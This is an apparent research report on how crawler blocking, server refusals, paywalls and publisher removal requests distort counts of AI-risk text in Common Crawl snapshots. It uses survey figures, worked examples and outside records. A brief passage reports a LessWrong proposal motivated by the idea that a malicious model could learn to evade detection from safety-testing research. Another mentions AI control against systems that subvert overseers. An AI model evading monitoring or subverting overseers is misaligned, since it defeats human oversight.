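In counts from 2025 and 2026, the share of sites that ban CCBot ranges from 9.5% to 75%, mainly because the counts cover different kinds of site. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, covers 504 publishers. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025*, by the public relations software company BuzzStream, covers the largest news sites in Britain and the United States. The software company Thunderbit checked the 10,000 most popular domains and could read the robots.txt files of 7,248.

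| Source | Sites checked | Ban CCBot | Ban GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, August/September 2025 | One million most visited sites | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Thunderbit, 2026 | 7,248 of the 10,000 most popular domains | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| IPTC, 2026 | 504 publishers | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| BuzzStream, published by January 2026 | About 100 of the largest news sites | 75% | 62% |

Comparing the 2025 figure for the top million sites with BuzzStream's would falsely suggest an eightfold rise. Even the two news counts differ greatly, because BuzzStream chose sites by traffic and larger publishers ban crawlers more often.

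In all three of the newer counts, bans on CCBot outnumber those on GPTBot, the reverse of the pattern in 2023 and 2024. Licensing deals with OpenAI probably explain part of the change. Because of this change, recent studies of GPTBot, which are more common than those of CCBot, may understate what Common Crawl has lost.

Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, examined 11,100 popular landing pages for its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) and found that 12.7% of sites banned at least one AI crawler by name. The share was 64% for newspaper sites, followed by 49% for publishing sites, while it was 23% for computer and video game sites.

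### Whether AI-risk text shifted towards forums

Many newspapers blocked CCBot within a year of the general press starting to cover extinction from AI. If forums and blogs did not block it, later snapshots would contain a larger proportion of forum posts, even if journalists and forum members kept writing as before.

A hypothetical snapshot from September 2023 has 10,000 AI-risk pages, 4,000 from news sites and 6,000 from forums and blogs. Among reputable outlets, 95.2% were open to CCBot then and 51.7% were open in May 2025. If these rates apply to the news sites, and open and closed outlets write about AI risk equally often, about 2,170 news pages remain in May 2025. If the number of forum and blog pages doesn't change, the total falls by 18% and their share rises from 60% to 73%.

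The real loss of news pages may well be greater, because the biggest newspapers are the most likely to have blocked crawlers. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that only nine of the 50 largest news sites in BuzzStream's data allowed CCBot. The New York Times, the BBC, the Associated Press and The Wall Street Journal blocked all 11 AI crawlers that BuzzStream checked. BuzzStream also lists The Guardian as blocking training crawlers. Politico, The Independent and Fox News allowed all 11.

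Smaller papers may make up for some of this. Local newspapers often reprint Associated Press articles, so a story about AI risk could still reach a snapshot through a paper that allows CCBot.

Press Gazette checked 106 news sites in February 2024 and found that The New York Times and the BBC were already blocking AI crawlers. To find out when either outlet first named CCBot, an analyst would have to look up its old robots.txt files in Common Crawl's archive.

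Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post among the newspapers that allowed OpenAI's crawlers in 2025, but BuzzStream reports that both banned every AI crawler it checked. The newspapers may have changed their rules between the two checks, or one of the sources may be wrong.

The evidence about AI-risk forums is older. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, which dates from November 2024 at the latest, links to the robots.txt files of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum, METR, the Alignment Research Center and the preprint server arXiv, and reports that none of these sites disallowed crawlers that collect text for language models. More than 40% of reputable news sites had banned CCBot by then, so the supposed shift towards forums is well supported up to late 2024.

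The evidence is weaker on whether LessWrong allows crawlers that collect training data. LessWrong offers simplified pages to AI agents, which shows that its developers want agents to use the site, but a site can welcome agents and still ban those crawlers. LessWrong's current robots.txt file would show whether it bans them. The Alignment Forum has its own robots.txt file.

There seems to be no published survey of the robots.txt rules on AI companies' research sites either. Checking them would require the file from every host, and checking the EA Forum would require the files from both the forum and its bot host.

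Longpre and colleagues name news, forums and social media as the main sources of new restrictions. They expected corpora that respect robots.txt to shift away from all three, towards the sites of organisations and online shops. If they are right, AI-risk text would lose news and discussion on general forums, and specialist forums and research groups would make up more of what remained.

Stack Exchange, a large network of question-and-answer sites, announced that from 10 December 2024 its robots.txt file would allow only crawlers it trusts. Such a file disallows all other crawlers without naming them, so a search of robots.txt files for "CCBot" could miss the restriction. The company had earlier dropped its rule against GPTBot after a deal with OpenAI.

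The company that hosts a blog often controls its robots.txt file. Liu and colleagues examined the eight hosting services that artists in two American professional associations used most. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file directly. Squarespace had a switch for banning AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists' sites there had a ban. Carbonmade banned CCBot and GPTBot for all its customers. A host's policy can therefore remove a blog from the snapshots even if the blogger has never heard of robots.txt.

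Substack's main site was among those that allowed all 11 crawlers, but Substack blogs with their own host names may not allow them all.

In 2025 a LessWrong member asked the site to let authors keep individual posts out of training data by ticking a box in the editor. The member argued that a model with bad intentions would be better at avoiding detection if it had read what researchers write about testing and monitoring AI systems.

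The member suggested several ways to carry this out. Later snapshots would not contain the post if LessWrong told CCBot to skip it in robots.txt or required visitors without an account to pass a CAPTCHA. A canary string, an unusual phrase that authors hide in a page so that developers can find the page and filter it out, would leave the post in the snapshot. Counts from raw snapshots would then include posts that developers had filtered out of their training data.

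Such a feature would remove posts selectively, because authors would be most likely to tick the box on posts about evading safety tests. Alignment research in the snapshots would then seem to be moving away from that subject. One commenter worried that developers would ignore the requests and that authors, feeling protected, would publish things they would otherwise have kept private. People would then be writing more on the subject while snapshots contained less of it. There seems to be no public sign that LessWrong has built the feature.

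### When a server refuses the crawler

A server can block CCBot even if the site's robots.txt allows it. It may send an error code, a test to prove that the visitor is human, or a page of fake content. The main study of such refusals began as *Web Crawl Refusals* (Ansar, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Twente.

Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025), in *Web Crawl Refusals*, examined the November/December 2023 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2023-50. They set aside sites that banned CCBot in robots.txt and collected the crawler's unsuccessful fetches from the others. They searched the text of these responses with 147 patterns written by hand to match refusal messages. One pattern matches the notice that a site uses a security service to protect itself from online attacks.

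About 800,000 sites, 1.68% of those in the snapshot, explicitly refused at least one request. Around 80% of these refused every request, so the snapshot contained none of their pages.

The true share must be higher, so the peer-reviewed paper *Web Crawl Refusals* (2025) gives the figure as "at least 1.68%". The patterns catch only messages that openly state a refusal, so they miss servers that send a blank page or a general error. The search also covered only unsuccessful fetches, so it would miss a server that sent a human-verification page or fake text with a success code. The 1.68% also excludes sites that banned CCBot in robots.txt.

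One company's policy accounted for most of the refusals. About 70% of the refusing sites used ModSecurity, a firewall program, and 92% of those were with Newfold Digital, a group of hosting companies that blocks CCBot. Newfold's rule affected over half a million sites. If some of them were blogs about AI risk, dropping the rule would return them all to the snapshots and increase the amount of AI risk discussion there, even if nobody had written anything new.

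The URL index can help an analyst tell a ban in robots.txt from a refusal by the server. After a ban, the crawler stops requesting pages, so the index has the robots.txt file but no new rows for pages, while a refusal leaves rows with error codes. Searching only for code 403 ("forbidden") misses some refusals, because the refusing servers used 31 different codes. Some sent 429, which is meant for visitors who make too many requests in a short time, but 40% of the sites using it never let the crawler in.

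Refusals also affect studies of robots.txt, because researchers cannot read a site's rules if its firewall rejects the request for the file. Liu and colleagues excluded sites where this happened, so their 40,455 sites may leave out some of those that block crawlers most strictly.

News sites refuse crawlers too. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About 17% of the reputable news sites refused both, and fewer than half of those also banned both in robots.txt. The others, roughly 9% of the reputable sites tested, would look at least partly open to anyone who read only their robots.txt. The team didn't test the name of Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so its refusal rate could be higher or lower.

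### Blocking by default

The refusal study covers the web in late 2023, before security companies made it easy to block AI crawlers. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for a large part of the web, introduced tools for this soon afterwards. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on new domains by default, unless the owner chose to allow them. As Ansar and colleagues point out, Cloudflare classifies CCBot as an AI bot, although Common Crawl doesn't train models.

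Cloudflare can also write part of a site's robots.txt file, as it does for the help pages of Panic, a software company. Cloudflare's section permits search engines to use the pages, opts out of AI training, and bans CCBot, GPTBot and seven other crawlers. Common Crawl's data also supports research and search tools, so a ban on CCBot blocks those uses as well as AI training.

Cloudflare blocks CCBot by default on new domains, but a blog that joined in 2015 stays open unless its owner changes the settings. If a group now published a scenario like *AI 2027* on a new domain behind Cloudflare and kept the default, CCBot could not fetch it, even if it were widely read. Snapshots since mid-2025 may therefore undercount the newest sites about AI risk while still including older sites that write about the subject less.

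## Paywalls and removal requests

A site can let CCBot in and still send it only part of each article. Subscription newspapers do this in different ways, and when one changes its method, most of its words can disappear from later snapshots while its page count stays level. Publishers can also ask Common Crawl to remove pages it collected years ago, which can lower the count for an old snapshot.

### How a paywall looks to the crawler

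Some newspapers send every visitor the full article, along with a script that runs in the reader's browser and hides the text from anyone who hasn't paid. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it stores the full article. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl explained this to Nayak (2025) in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, writing that if such a site hasn't blocked CCBot in robots.txt, the crawler "will have no idea that there is a paywall".

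Other newspapers check for a subscription on their own servers and send non-subscribers only the headline and opening lines. CCBot always gets this short version because it never logs in or sends the cookies that sites use to recognise returning visitors.

Some newspapers let each visitor read a few articles a month before asking for payment. If the site keeps count with a cookie, each of CCBot's requests looks like a first visit, and the crawler gets the full text.

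In an invented example, a newspaper has 200 articles on AI risk in each of two snapshots, and the full articles average 1,000 words. Between the snapshots, the newspaper switches from hiding the text with a script to sending non-subscribers only the first 80 words. In 70 of the articles, those 80 words mention the danger from AI.

| | Script hides the text | Server sends 80 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
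| Pages captured | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Words captured | 200,000 | 16,000 | −92% |
| Pages whose captured text mentions AI risk | 200 | 70 | −65% |

The number of pages about AI risk from the newspaper would not change, but their total word count would fall almost to zero, even though its journalists had written as much as before. A filtered corpus could lose these pages entirely, since developers usually drop very short pages, as the Olmo 3 team did.

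If the average number of words extracted from a newspaper's pages falls sharply from one snapshot to the next, the newspaper has probably changed its paywall. The stored length of each page, which the URL index records, is a poorer guide. The missing 920 words take up about 5.5 kilobytes, and the average page in the October 2025 snapshot had about 200 kilobytes of content before compression, so the page would shrink by less than 3%.

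### Articles that close after a few weeks

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, told Zhang (2025) in *Questions on News Common Crawl data* that publishers often leave an article open at first so that search engines will list it, then put it behind the paywall after 7 to 30 days. He said CCBot sometimes arrives before then.

Whether the archive gets the full text then depends partly on how often Common Crawl crawls. Each crawl lasts about two weeks. An article that stays open for 7 days is open during part of a crawl if the newspaper published it during the crawl or in the week before, a span of 21 days. The five snapshots in 2023 had spans totaling 105 days, or 29% of the year. With monthly snapshots, the total is 252 days, or 69%.

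| Time before the article closes | Open during a crawl, five snapshots a year | Open during a crawl, twelve snapshots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 29% | 69% |
| 30 days | 60% | 100% |

These are upper limits, because the crawler also has to find the article before it closes. But if the crawler's chance of finding an open article stayed the same, the number of full articles the archive gained in a year from such a newspaper could have more than doubled since 2023, even if the newspaper published no more than before. The effect appears in yearly and cumulative totals, while a single snapshot has about the same chance of catching an open article as it had in 2023.

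If the crawler returns after an article has gone behind a paywall, it stores only the shortened version. An analyst who wants the full text should therefore keep the earliest capture of each URL.

### The dispute of November 2025

On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*, by the journalist Alex Reisner. Reisner accused Common Crawl of archiving paywalled articles that AI companies used for training, misleading publishers who asked for removals, and hiding what its archives held. Common Crawl replied the same day with *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), which calls the article's claims "false and misleading" and denies that the organisation lied to anyone.

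The two sides disagree less about paywalls than it seems. Common Crawl says that its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, doesn't log in to sites and doesn't try to evade restrictions. This can be true while the archive contains thousands of articles that a reader would have to pay for, because some newspapers send the full text to everyone. Lindahl had made this point on the public mailing list six months earlier.

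According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), The Atlantic found that articles from The New York Times and from Danish publishers were still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Common Crawl doesn't dispute this in its reply, but says it can't edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for a removal, Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes the old captures inaccessible through its public search tools and indexes.

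The charge of masking rests on Reisner's finding that the public search omits archived pages from over 1,000 domains. Common Crawl says that a "no captures" result reflects how it generates its indexes and does not prove removal. But it also says that it hides these pages from the search while keeping them in the files, so Reisner's finding stands. The remaining dispute is over what Common Crawl told the publishers.

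Publishers have since repeated the complaint. The News Media Alliance, an American trade body, says in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that some of its members sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier, without success. Tobitt reported in June 2026 that Digital Content Next, another trade body, had sent a cease-and-desist letter. In it, Digital Content Next says that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying and then, after long delays, said the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. Common Crawl maintains that nobody there ever called the removals instant or complete.

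Common Crawl could in principle publish replacement files without the disputed pages. The News Media Alliance letter points out that Common Crawl's terms of use reserve the right to remove any crawled content at any time. Replacing the files would take a lot of work, though, because the index locates each page by its file and its position in that file, so Common Crawl would need to update the index for every file it replaced.

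### How a removal changes an old count

Hidden pages stay in the archive files, so an analyst can get different counts for the same old snapshot. A search of the index would miss these pages, but a search of the extracted text should still find them.

Suppose a 2019 snapshot contains 1,000 AI-risk pages, 600 of them from publishers that later demand removal. A 2025 snapshot contains 3,000, none from those publishers, because they had already blocked CCBot. The number of pages in the files has tripled. If Common Crawl hides the 600 old pages from its index, an analyst using the index will find only 400 pages in the 2019 snapshot and calculate 7.5-fold growth.

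A removal that affects only old snapshots makes growth look faster. Two people could run the same search a year apart and get different trends, even if neither makes a mistake. Analysts should keep a dated copy of the index results and report the search date.

Common Crawl's reply refers to its public tools and indexes in general, so it is unclear whether the downloadable table with one row per capture also omits the hidden pages. An analyst could test this by checking whether the addresses in one segment's text files also appear in the table. FineWeb offers another check, because its developers took the text from the archive files and published the corpus in 2024. It probably still contains many of the hidden pages, unless the developers have removed them too.

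Removals can be large. After a formal notice from BREIN, a Dutch foundation that enforces copyright for publishers and other rights holders, Common Crawl made two million Dutch newspaper articles "inaccessible" (BREIN, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). That word is consistent with Common Crawl's own account of hiding pages without deleting them. If one in a thousand of those articles discussed AI risk, 2,000 pages on the subject would have disappeared from searches. Few would be in English, so the removal could greatly change a count of Dutch text while barely affecting a count of English text.

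### The New York Times

Lindahl described to Zhang how the New York Times withdrew from Common Crawl in stages. Common Crawl used to crawl the newspaper's pages because they were public. The Times then blocked CCBot in robots.txt, and the crawler stopped. The Times also sent a legal demand that Common Crawl erase its past crawls. The demand became public when the newspaper included it in a submission to the US Copyright Office.

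Common Crawl agreed, but the pages stayed in the archive, and Lindahl advises researchers to use none of them.

Zhang, an undergraduate at the University of California, Davis, had written to the mailing list after reading a study that took New York Times articles from Common Crawl. Zhang had searched the archive and found nothing that needed a subscription. The reason is unclear from the exchange, but the study may have used captures that Common Crawl later hid, or Zhang may have searched snapshots from after the block. Either way, a researcher trying to repeat a published count of Times articles may now get a much lower number.

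Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (September 2024) reported that Common Crawl had stopped crawling a number of Danish news sites and would review its existing data to remove their articles. The alliance also pointed out that other datasets contain copies, including Google's C4, which people downloaded almost 200,000 times in July and August of that year. Removals by Common Crawl don't affect those copies, so a count of Danish news in C4 would stay the same even if Common Crawl deleted every original.

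### The opt-out registry

Until September 2025, outsiders had no list of the sites that Common Crawl had stopped crawling for legal reasons. In April 2025, Lindahl told Nayak that users don't "directly see" publishers who send legal letters. A newspaper could disappear from the snapshots even though its robots.txt file allowed crawling and no requests were refused, and an analyst would have had no public record to explain why.

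Common Crawl (2025) then published its Opt-Out Registry, which it describes as covering every legal request it has received. The registry is meant to show people who use the data which owners have asked to be left out. A month earlier, Skrenta had told Zhang that the registry would list hosts to avoid in training sets, to spare developers complaints from "potentially litigious publishers".

The registry covers only legal requests. A site that blocks CCBot in robots.txt but hasn't made a legal request isn't on it, so the registry is much shorter than a list of all sites closed to the crawler would be. Adding a site to the registry doesn't remove its captures from the old archive files, and Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* notes that anyone can still download them.

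Common Crawl's announcement gives no total. Tobitt reported in June 2026 that a single entry from the News Media Alliance covered more than 900 news websites, so the whole list must be longer than that. Counting lines would overstate the number of sites, because the domain list attached to the alliance's letter repeats some names. The Florida news site tcpalm.com appears at least four times.

Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that the 20 publishers behind that letter included CNN, NBC and USA Today. Another 12 publishers had already sent their own requests. Together they include many of the outlets that write about AI most often.

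| Kind of coverage | Publishers on the registry |
|---|---|
| General and business news | The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Guardian, BBC, Financial Times, Associated Press, Reuters, CNN, NBC News |
| Technology news | The Verge, CNET, ZDNET, Mashable |
| Health and medical news | STAT |
| Essays and explanatory articles | The Atlantic, The Economist, Vox |

Advance Publications, which owns Condé Nast, is also on the list, though its entry may not cover Condé Nast's magazines. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, is on the list too.

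Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the organisation continues to refine the registry, and the menu on its *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) labels it the "Opt-Out Ledger". In its letter, the News Media Alliance complains that the link to the registry is one of 27 at the bottom of the home page, and that nothing there tells users not to use the listed publishers' work.

### Which AI-risk text is most exposed

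News reports are the AI-risk text most likely to be missing from Common Crawl, because many newspapers block CCBot in robots.txt, many have paywalls, and the biggest have also demanded removal of their old pages.

Reprints in local papers now make up for less of the loss. The Associated Press is on the registry, and the April 2026 letter added the local papers of USA Today Co. and McClatchy, along with dozens of small-town titles from CherryRoad Media and Emmerich Newspapers.

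The Internet Archive, the obvious substitute for Common Crawl, is losing access to the same publishers. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access to their journalism* (2026) reports that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. have begun blocking it, and that more than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit its access. The publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from the archive, although none has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. Some articles missing from Common Crawl will therefore be missing from the Internet Archive too.

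Paywalls and removal requests probably reduce the archive's coverage of opinion articles and magazine essays more, per article, than its coverage of news. Several newspapers usually report the same event, so a reader of the archive can still learn of a new warning from AI researchers if half of the reports are missing. An essay in The Atlantic or an opinion article in The Washington Post normally appears in only one place. Paywalls that send only the opening lines also affect these pieces most, because an essay often begins with an anecdote and doesn't mention AI until later, so a subject count based on those lines would miss it.

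The April 2026 letter includes an entry for Fandom, which hosts thousands of fan-written encyclopedias about films, games and television. Fandom asked to add fandom.com and all of its subdomains. The keyword filter that Tice and colleagues used flags pages that name Skynet and similar fictional machines, so counts made with it could fall when Fandom's pages leave the snapshots.

Paywalls and removal requests barely affect specialist writing on AI risk. LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and the research pages of AI companies and safety organisations are free to read. arXiv's papers and abstracts are also free, and the abstracts are on ordinary web pages that the crawler can store as text. None of the publishers that the News Media Alliance, Tobitt or Search Engine Journal name as being on the registry is an AI-risk forum, a safety organisation or a preprint server. Forum members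 also quote newspaper articles in their posts, so fragments of the missing journalism survive there.

Several people who write about AI risk publish on Substack, where an author can reserve a post for paying subscribers and show other visitors, including CCBot, only a preview. If a writer of free essays starts charging for half of them, the number of posts in the snapshots can stay the same while the number of words falls, as it does when a newspaper adds a paywall.

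## Separating growth in writing from changes in coverage

The number of AI-risk pages can change between snapshots because people wrote more or less about the topic or because the crawl covered different pages, so an analyst needs evidence from outside the crawl to separate the two. Such evidence includes forums' own archives and researchers' yearly counts of AI safety papers and newspaper articles.

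### LessWrong's own numbers

LessWrong's staff announce the results of a yearly vote on the best posts, along with the number of posts from the year under review. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives 5,330 posts for 2022, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives 6,264 for 2023, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives 4,826 for 2024. The forum's output therefore rose by 18% and then fell by 23%.

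These totals cover every subject, and the mix of subjects has changed. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a member of the LessWrong team, reports that none of the forum's six main topic tags covered more than 30% of posts in 2021. From April 2022, the number of posts tagged AI rose steeply while most other tags stayed level. The post links the rise to two pessimistic essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, to the release of PaLM and DALL-E 2, and to new programmes that were bringing people into alignment research. All of this happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which most people would expect to have caused the rise. An increase in the forum's AI text in mid-2022 is therefore probably real.

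The totals can also be used to test coverage. Suppose a later snapshot contains 2,500 LessWrong posts dated 2023 and 2,400 dated 2024. The crawler has captured 40% of the 2023 posts and 50% of the 2024 posts, even though the two counts are almost equal.

Moderators affect the totals too. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, wrote in December 2025 that submissions of new content to the site had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the forum's policy on AI-written text. The number of approved posts could therefore stay level while submissions rose. Some rejected material appears on a public moderation page, so the crawler could capture text that the forum's archive leaves out.

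Forum archives can also contain posts dated before the forum existed. The earliest post in the May 2026 archive of LessWrong is dated 1 January 2005, four years before the site opened, because the forum has imported older writing. The EA Forum's data includes a post dated 1972. Archives also omit anything that authors deleted before the copy was made, so early years appear to contain less writing than they did.

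### From paperclips to chatbots

One group of researchers used LessWrong's data service to collect 901 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. LessWrong published about 11,600 posts in 2022 and 2023, so these two tags cover only about 8% of its posts in a period when AI was the forum's main subject. The number of AI-risk posts on LessWrong therefore depends heavily on which tags the analyst counts.

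The researchers read some of the posts closely and found two ways of writing about risk. Abstract posts reason about future superintelligent systems, such as one that turns the world into paperclips. Tangible posts discuss harm from existing systems, such as a demonstration that anyone can strip the safety training from an openly released model for less than $200.

To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences of each kind. A small language model converted the sentences and posts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and a program used these to measure how similar each post was to each sentence. A post's score for each kind was 70% its similarity to the closest sentence and 30% its average similarity to all 32. The program assigned the post to the kind with the higher score. Three people also sorted 40 of the posts by hand, then discussed them and agreed on an answer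 for each. The program matched those answers 85% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 80% of the time before discussion.

Among the 884 posts left after cleaning, the tangible share rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT's release. The researchers thought this overstated the change because many posts mix abstract and tangible risks, so they also placed each post on a scale from abstract to tangible and kept only the 55% that the program had scored with reasonable confidence. On that measure, the discussion moved towards tangible risk by 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and by 0.29 after GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The GPT-4 result was no longer statistically significant under a stricter confidence threshold.

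This kind of comparison can't show that the releases caused the change, because AI posts on the forum had been multiplying since April 2022 and the two releases came only three and a half months apart.

The shift probably has only a small effect on keyword counts. Suppose a word list from the early years matches 90% of abstract posts and 40% of tangible ones. It would match 76% of the posts from the year before ChatGPT and 70% of those from the year after, so the count would understate growth by about 7%. Losing a few large newspapers from a snapshot could easily cause a bigger error.

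### Research papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper as being about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract. The project separates AI safety from work on truthfulness, reliability and fairness.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
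|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew 7.4-fold, as the conferences almost doubled in size and safety's share of papers quadrupled. The steepest rise came in 2024, when LessWrong's total output fell by 23%, so neither record is a good substitute for the other.

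The conference record omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Only 9 of its 2,328 safety papers are about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. Yet a post on AI control came first in LessWrong's vote for 2023.

A count by site could also miss much of the growth in safety papers, because most of it has come from researchers outside the organisations whose websites an analyst would think to list. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the project's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the project could retrieve had one, or 16%. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, which would barely change the result.

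The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, has a much broader record. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research, and that the yearly number grew by 312%. The conference project found only 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023. ETO covers far more outlets and uses a looser definition, and it warns that its classifier produces some false positives. Comparing a Common Crawl count with either record will mean little unless both use the same definition of safety.

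ETO's totals cover only articles with English titles and abstracts, yet much of the growth they show is outside the United States. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Over that period, American output grew by 66%, Chinese output by 365%, and Indian output, from a small base, by 1,481%. A list of American labs and universities would therefore understate the growth in research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extends the data only to 2024, so they can't yet help with the most recent snapshots.

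### Newspaper articles

An outside record would help most for news, because so many publishers have closed their sites to the crawler. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched all 387,051 articles in The Wall Street Journal's archive from 2016 to 2025. Shen counted an article as AI-risk news if it contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one term from a list about risk. The 7,787 articles that qualified rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022.

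If the Journal published about the same number of articles each year, it ran about 120 articles on AI risk in 2016 and about 3,000 in 2025, a 25-fold rise. The newspaper now bans Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so recent snapshots probably contain few or none of its articles.

Most of those articles would not meet this report's definition of AI-risk text. An article can be counted if it mentions AI in one paragraph and a risk in another. Shen used software to group the articles into 18 recurring themes, 4 of which had no clear connection to AI risk. Shen matched the other 14 to a standard list of seven types of AI risk, and they fell under privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. None fell under the type closest to existential risk, which covers the safety and failures of AI systems themselves.

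The matching was loose, however. The peaks in the misinformation category came mainly from news about regulation, including the European Union's AI Act and the safety commitments AI companies made to governments. Some articles on the dangers of advanced AI may therefore be recorded under another category. The Journal's figures are good evidence that newspapers wrote far more about AI's harms after 2022, but weak evidence of how much they wrote about extinction.

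The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI, and it had recorded about 18,900 incidents and hazards by November 2026. According to the OECD, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This can happen if news about AI products, investment and politics grew faster. An analyst could then report a decline by dividing by AI news, or a steep rise by dividing by all news.

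OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained coverage relative to others, some fluctuate, and some have declined. A total can therefore combine growth in some themes with decline in others. The OECD's monitor groups reports by event, so a hundred articles on one incident count once. It also leaves out opinion articles and warnings that don't concern a particular incident or hazard, which include much of what newspapers publish about existential risk.

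### Captures, coverage and snapshot size

These records show that writing about AI's dangers has grown, but none covers the whole web. To measure the growth from snapshots, the analyst has to deal with coverage directly. For each kind of site,

captured pages = existing pages × coverage

and the share of AI-risk text in a snapshot is

share = (captured forum pages + captured news pages + …) / all pages in the snapshot

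For each kind of site, a snapshot gives only the number of pages captured, which is the number of existing pages multiplied by coverage, the share of them that the crawler captures. Both of those numbers are unknown. If the crawler captures 24,000 news pages, there might be 40,000 online at 60% coverage or 120,000 at 20%. Paris and colleagues leave the problem of distinguishing real growth from declining coverage for future work.

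The following example uses real snapshot sizes, from March/April 2023 and October 2026, but the other numbers are invented.

| | First snapshot | Second snapshot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum pages online | 10,000 | 20,000 | +100% |
| Forum coverage | 50% | 50% | none |
| Forum pages captured | 5,000 | 10,000 | +100% |
| News pages online | 40,000 | 120,000 | +200% |
| News coverage | 60% | 20% | −67% |
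| News pages captured | 24,000 | 24,000 | none |
| **All AI-risk pages online** | 50,000 | 140,000 | **+180%** |
| **All AI-risk pages captured** | 29,000 | 34,000 | **+17%** |
| All pages in the snapshot | 3.1 billion | 2.16 billion | −30% |
| **AI-risk captures per million** | 9.4 | 15.7 | **+68%** |

Writing about AI risk nearly tripled, while the raw count grew by 17%. The newspapers wrote three times as much about it, but the crawler's coverage of them fell by two thirds, so their raw count stayed the same.

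The share comes closer to the truth, but only by luck. Its change is the product of three factors. Real writing grew by a factor of 2.80, average coverage fell by a factor of 0.419 (from 58% to 24%), and the smaller snapshot raised the share by a factor of 1.435:

2.80 × 0.419 × 1.435 ≈ 1.68

The snapshot shrank, which partly offset the effect of falling coverage on the share. If the snapshot had stayed the same size, the share would have grown by 17%, like the raw count. If the snapshot had grown, the share could have fallen even though writing had nearly tripled.

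Changes in coverage also distort the mix of sources. Forum pages fell from 20% to 14% of the AI-risk pages online but rose from 17% to 29% of those Common Crawl captured. The discussion was spreading to newspapers, but the snapshots alone make it look as though it was moving to specialist forums.

### Following the sites that stayed open

A fixed panel is a set of sites that were open to the crawler in every snapshot being compared. Because every count covers the same sites, a newspaper that closes its site to the crawler can't lower the trend.

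In the example, suppose news coverage fell because sites with two thirds of the news pages closed to the crawler. Suppose also that the crawler still captures 60% of the pages on the open sites, and that open and closed sites grew equally fast. The panel then consists of the forums and the open news sites, which hold a third of the news pages.

| | First snapshot | Second snapshot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
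| Forum captures | 5,000 | 10,000 | +100% |
| Captures from news sites that stayed open | 8,000 | 24,000 | +200% |
| Panel total | 13,000 | 34,000 | +162% |

The panel recovers the growth of each kind of site exactly. Its estimate of total growth is slightly too low because news makes up a smaller share of the panel than of the web, and news grew faster.

The result depends on the assumption that open and closed sites grew equally fast, which is doubtful. Large, reputable newspapers have closed to crawlers far more often than other outlets, and they may have hired more reporters to cover AI. If they did, the panel understates growth. An open site that publishes hundreds of machine-written articles on AI doom would instead make the panel overstate it.

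A panel also leaves out every site that opened after the first snapshot, and it misses more of them as the period gets longer. A panel that begins in 2023 could not include the website of *AI 2027* or a blog that a research group started later. It also leaves out sites that shut down, so it includes only those that lasted the whole period.

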